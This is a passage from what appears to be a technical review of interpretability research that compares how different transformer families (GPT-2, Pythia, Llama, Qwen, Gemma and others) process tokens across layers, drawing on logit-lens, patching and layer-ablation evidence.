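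The study's main result is that, in all three models, the average angle between the two contexts' hidden states was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the late ones, while the difference between the predicted next tokens kept growing. In Qwen, for example, the median cosine distance rose from 0.38 to 0.63, then fell to 0.42. This is compatible with Haim and McNamee's finding that the angle between two states tracks how much their predictions differ in late layers, because they compared pairs of states within a layer. Pairs with wider angles can have more different predictions at every late layer even if all the angles shrink from one layer to the next.

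### Real words among the top guesses

The sharpest contrast between models comes from Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. They gave Pythia-160M, GPT-2 Small and RoBERTa 2,398 unfinished sentences, took the logit lens's top ten guesses at each layer, and counted how many were in a list of English words. The share of real words followed a different curve in each model:

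- In Pythia, it started very low, rose quickly and levelled off around layer 10 of 13 (the model has 12 layers, so the count presumably includes the embedding).
- In GPT-2, it was fairly high throughout, dropped just before the last layer and then rose sharply.
- In RoBERTa, it started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again.

For a sentence describing Easter Island's ecosystem as "suffering from the effects of", Pythia's top predictions at layer 2 were nearly all strings of brackets and symbols, while GPT-2's at layer 1 included "the", "a" and "an".

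Much of this contrast probably comes from the lens. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which means that the embedding and unembedding are the same matrix $E$. Ignoring position and normalisation, the lens applied to the embedding $e_v$ of a word $v$ then gives word $u$ the logit

$$e_u \cdot e_v$$

which is high for $v$ itself and for words with similar vectors, and these are mostly real words. Pythia has a separate unembedding, so the logit is $w_u \cdot e_v$, where $w_u$ is the row for $u$ in a different matrix. Nothing in the architecture makes that product high for a real word. The low start of Pythia's curve may therefore mean only that its early states aren't in the coordinates of its unembedding. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also suggest the separate matrices as the cause, but they did not test this.

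Gupta and colleagues' results with the tuned lens support this explanation. They found that the ten most common tokens made up most of the top guesses after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. But that model is much larger than Pythia-160M, and a tuned lens may introduce common words on its own, so the best check would be to repeat the count on Pythia-160M with both lenses. The count also needs a baseline, because Pythia's tokenizer was trained on a collection with many scientific papers and its vocabulary may contain fewer real words than GPT-2's. If so, even random guesses would score lower for Pythia.

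RoBERTa doesn't belong in this comparison. It is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas an autoregressive model writes text from left to right. To get a next-word guess from RoBERTa, the researchers put a mask token at the end of each unfinished sentence, so the hidden state started from the mask's embedding rather than the last word's.

The two autoregressive models, Pythia and GPT-2, agree closely at the output. Their final probabilities for about 52,000 human-written completions had a correlation of 0.92. The curves are weak evidence that the two models choose words in different ways, but the paper's main argument, that psychologists shouldn't treat language models as interchangeable, doesn't depend on what causes the curves.

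### Factual recall in Qwen and Llama

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* reports a difference between model families, based on interventions. The researchers added noise to the subject's embedding, which lowered the probability of the right answer, and then restored the clean output of attention or of an MLP at one layer. Restoring early MLPs helped most in GPT and Llama models, while in Qwen models, restoring early attention also helped a lot.

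The two families looked similar in another of their tests. In the layers with the most concentrated effects, they restored the hidden state but left the output of either the MLP or attention corrupted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, corrupting the MLP removed 84% of the benefit of the restoration, and corrupting attention removed 8%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 89% and 11%. The researchers argue that this test underrates attention because information can bypass a single blocked layer. When they set attention to zero in five neighbouring early layers, most Qwen models lost much of their information about the subject.

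But so did Llama-3.2-3B, and early attention made an important contribution in GPT-2 Large in the restoration test. The contrast is therefore a tendency with exceptions on both sides. Further training seems to have little effect on it. Qwen and Llama models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 generally resembled the models they were built from, although one gave inconsistent results.

### New steps or the same steps stretched

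A deeper model could spread the same steps as a shallower one over more layers, or it could use its extra layers for steps that the shallower model has too few layers to perform. The three-word model can illustrate both. If we replace each of its three layers with two that each add half as much, " Paris" ties with " London" at layer 3 of 6 and leads from layer 4, the same relative depth as layer 2 of 3. If we instead keep the three layers and add three new ones on top, " Paris" leads from layer 2 of 6, unless the new layers change the answer.

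Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this with two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and one with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every layer $m$ of the small model and every layer $l$ of the large one, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the large model's hidden state, and measured the error

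$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}_l - f_{lm}(h^{\text{1.5B}}_m)\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}_l\rVert}$$

The best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth in the two models. The middle of the small model, for example, best predicted the middle of the large one. If the large model added new steps at the end, its late layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

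This seems right as a broad description, but the test could miss new steps. Both models start from the same tokens, end with predictions for the same text and change gradually in between, so we'd expect some match by relative depth in any case. The error also depends mostly on the largest parts of the hidden state, so a new step that adds a small but decisive vector would hardly affect it. The method needs two models with the same tokenizer, so it can't easily compare families.

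Results from Hu and colleagues are consistent with stretching within the Qwen2.5 family. In the instruct models on HellaSwag, the switch from erasing to strengthening moved from layer 16 in the smallest model to layer 43 in the largest, but its relative depth stayed between 0.58 and 0.69. The lens-based criteria were less stable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL criterion gave a relative depth of 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.07 on school mathematics.

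If deeper models combine intermediate results in their extra layers, they should use those layers more for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues found no such effect, with 20 questions at each level of difficulty. But Curth and colleagues found that in four of their larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of relation words began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. They suggest that studies that average over many answer tokens miss this. However, the models also did better on the short chains, and when a probability curve ends higher, its rise tends to be visible earlier even if the timing of the computation is the same. Scaling each curve by its final value before comparing them would help separate differences in timing from differences in final probability.

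### Architecture and training as causes

Families differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference to a single design choice.

Position encoding is the best candidate explanation for why some models assemble words in fewer layers than others. In the twelve-model comparison, rotary models generally needed fewer layers than those with learned absolute positions. However, no two models differed only in position encoding, so other differences could account for the result.

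**Parallel attention and MLP** should slow down some steps. In most models, the MLP of a layer receives what attention has just added, but in Pythia and GPT-J it doesn't:

$$\text{sequential: } \text{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell) \qquad \text{parallel: } \text{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

If attention retrieves the first piece of a word and an MLP combines it with the last, a model that runs attention and then the MLP can do both steps in one layer, while a model that runs them in parallel needs two. GPT-J runs them in parallel, yet it assembled two-piece words in fewer layers than any of the other eleven models, so the parallel design can't delay assembly by much.

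Tied embeddings affect what a logit lens returns in early layers, which can distort comparisons both between families, such as GPT-2 (tied) and Pythia (untied), and within a family. Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters have tied embeddings and larger ones don't, so a lens result that changes with size in this family may be caused by the tying rather than by size.

Training with dropout might make layers more redundant. GPT-2's developers used dropout and Pythia's did not, which could help explain why swapping the last two layers harms GPT-2 less than Pythia. However, the number of layers could also explain this difference, and Chinchilla showed the Hydra effect without dropout.

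**Mixture-of-experts** models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few for each token and gives each a weight $g_k$:

$$\text{MLP}_\ell(x) = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_k(x)\,\text{Expert}_k(x)$$

In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can change which experts run, so it may switch the model to a different computation rather than only change the input to the same one. Deleting one expert affects only the tokens that would have used it. Of the six models Hu compared, words settled latest in gpt-oss-20B, which is a mixture-of-experts model but also differs in its training. Csordás and colleagues also trained MoEUT, a small model that combines experts with layers that share weights, on synthetic mathematics, and found that it used more of its depth than an ordinary transformer. They credit the shared weights, but the test doesn't separate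 their effect from that of the experts.

Architecture alone doesn't predict the results well. Scott and colleagues ablated one layer at a time by setting its activations to zero, then measured how much of the difference between two meanings survived. In GPT-2 and Qwen, ablating a layer in the first half did far more damage than ablating a late one. In Llama, the hidden states for the two meanings stayed distinct whichever layer was ablated, but the difference between the predictions almost vanished. Llama and Qwen share their normalisation, position encoding, attention design and type of MLP, while GPT-2 differs from both on all four. The models also differ in size by a factor of more than 200.

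The better experiments change one thing in one model. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a design whose layers vary in width. Through much of the early and middle network, the logit lens gave the correct token a higher probability in this design, and its predictions had lower entropy.

Training can also change the depth at which a word becomes readable, even when the architecture stays the same. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on 1,000 family stories. When they made small changes to the attention weights alone, relation words became readable at about the same depth as before. When they adjusted all the weights, the words became readable much earlier, especially in larger models, but the models lost their general ability to write text. Some of the differences between families may therefore come from their training data and settings.

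### How general each step is

Interventions support the early steps most broadly. The evidence for several later steps comes mainly from lenses or the weights.

| Claimed step | Families tested | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers assemble split words | eight, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Gemma 2 | patching | holds in all twelve models, at different speeds |
| The first layer turns towards the next token | GPT-2, Pythia | linear maps, removing weights | holds in both |
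| First guesses are mostly common words | four models, including Pythia and Llama 3 | tuned lens | similar pattern; the lens may contribute |
| Early MLPs collect facts about the subject | GPT, Llama, Qwen | restoring and blocking parts | MLPs matter in all three; early attention also matters in most Qwen models |
| The country comes before its capital | mainly GPT-2, GPT-J and BLOOM | logit lens, inserting vectors | found in most models; the inserted vectors worked less well in GPT-J |
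| Meaning comes before the written form | mainly Llama 2 | logit lens | little evidence from other families |
| The type of answer is readable about two thirds of the way up | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen, Llama 3 | logit lens, some patching | holds roughly; the depth varies by family |
| The model prepares a rhyme at the line break | Gemma, Qwen3, Llama 3 | patching, steering | clear only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
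| Middle layers tolerate deletion | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 | deleting layers | holds; sensitivity of the last layers varies |
| Neurons that suppress words follow those that promote them | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | weights | holds; gated MLPs need a different test |
| The top word settles late | Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss | logit lens | more than half of tokens settle in the top quarter in five of six models |
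| Deeper models stretch the same steps | Qwen2.5 | linear maps | found in one pair of models |

None of these comparisons includes the large open mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi series) or Zhipu AI (the GLM series). The tested models with "DeepSeek" in their names are Qwen and Llama models with further training. Newer open models such as Qwen 3.6 27B appear only in single experiments.

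All the published evidence on this question for closed models is about Claude, because Anthropic's researchers can read and change its hidden states. There is no comparable published evidence for OpenAI's closed GPT models, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, although the companies may have unpublished results. Outside researchers can only study an open model as a substitute. *Surrogate Fidelity* examines when such a substitute can explain a closed model. Similar outputs don't show that it can, because two models can predict the same word for different reasons.
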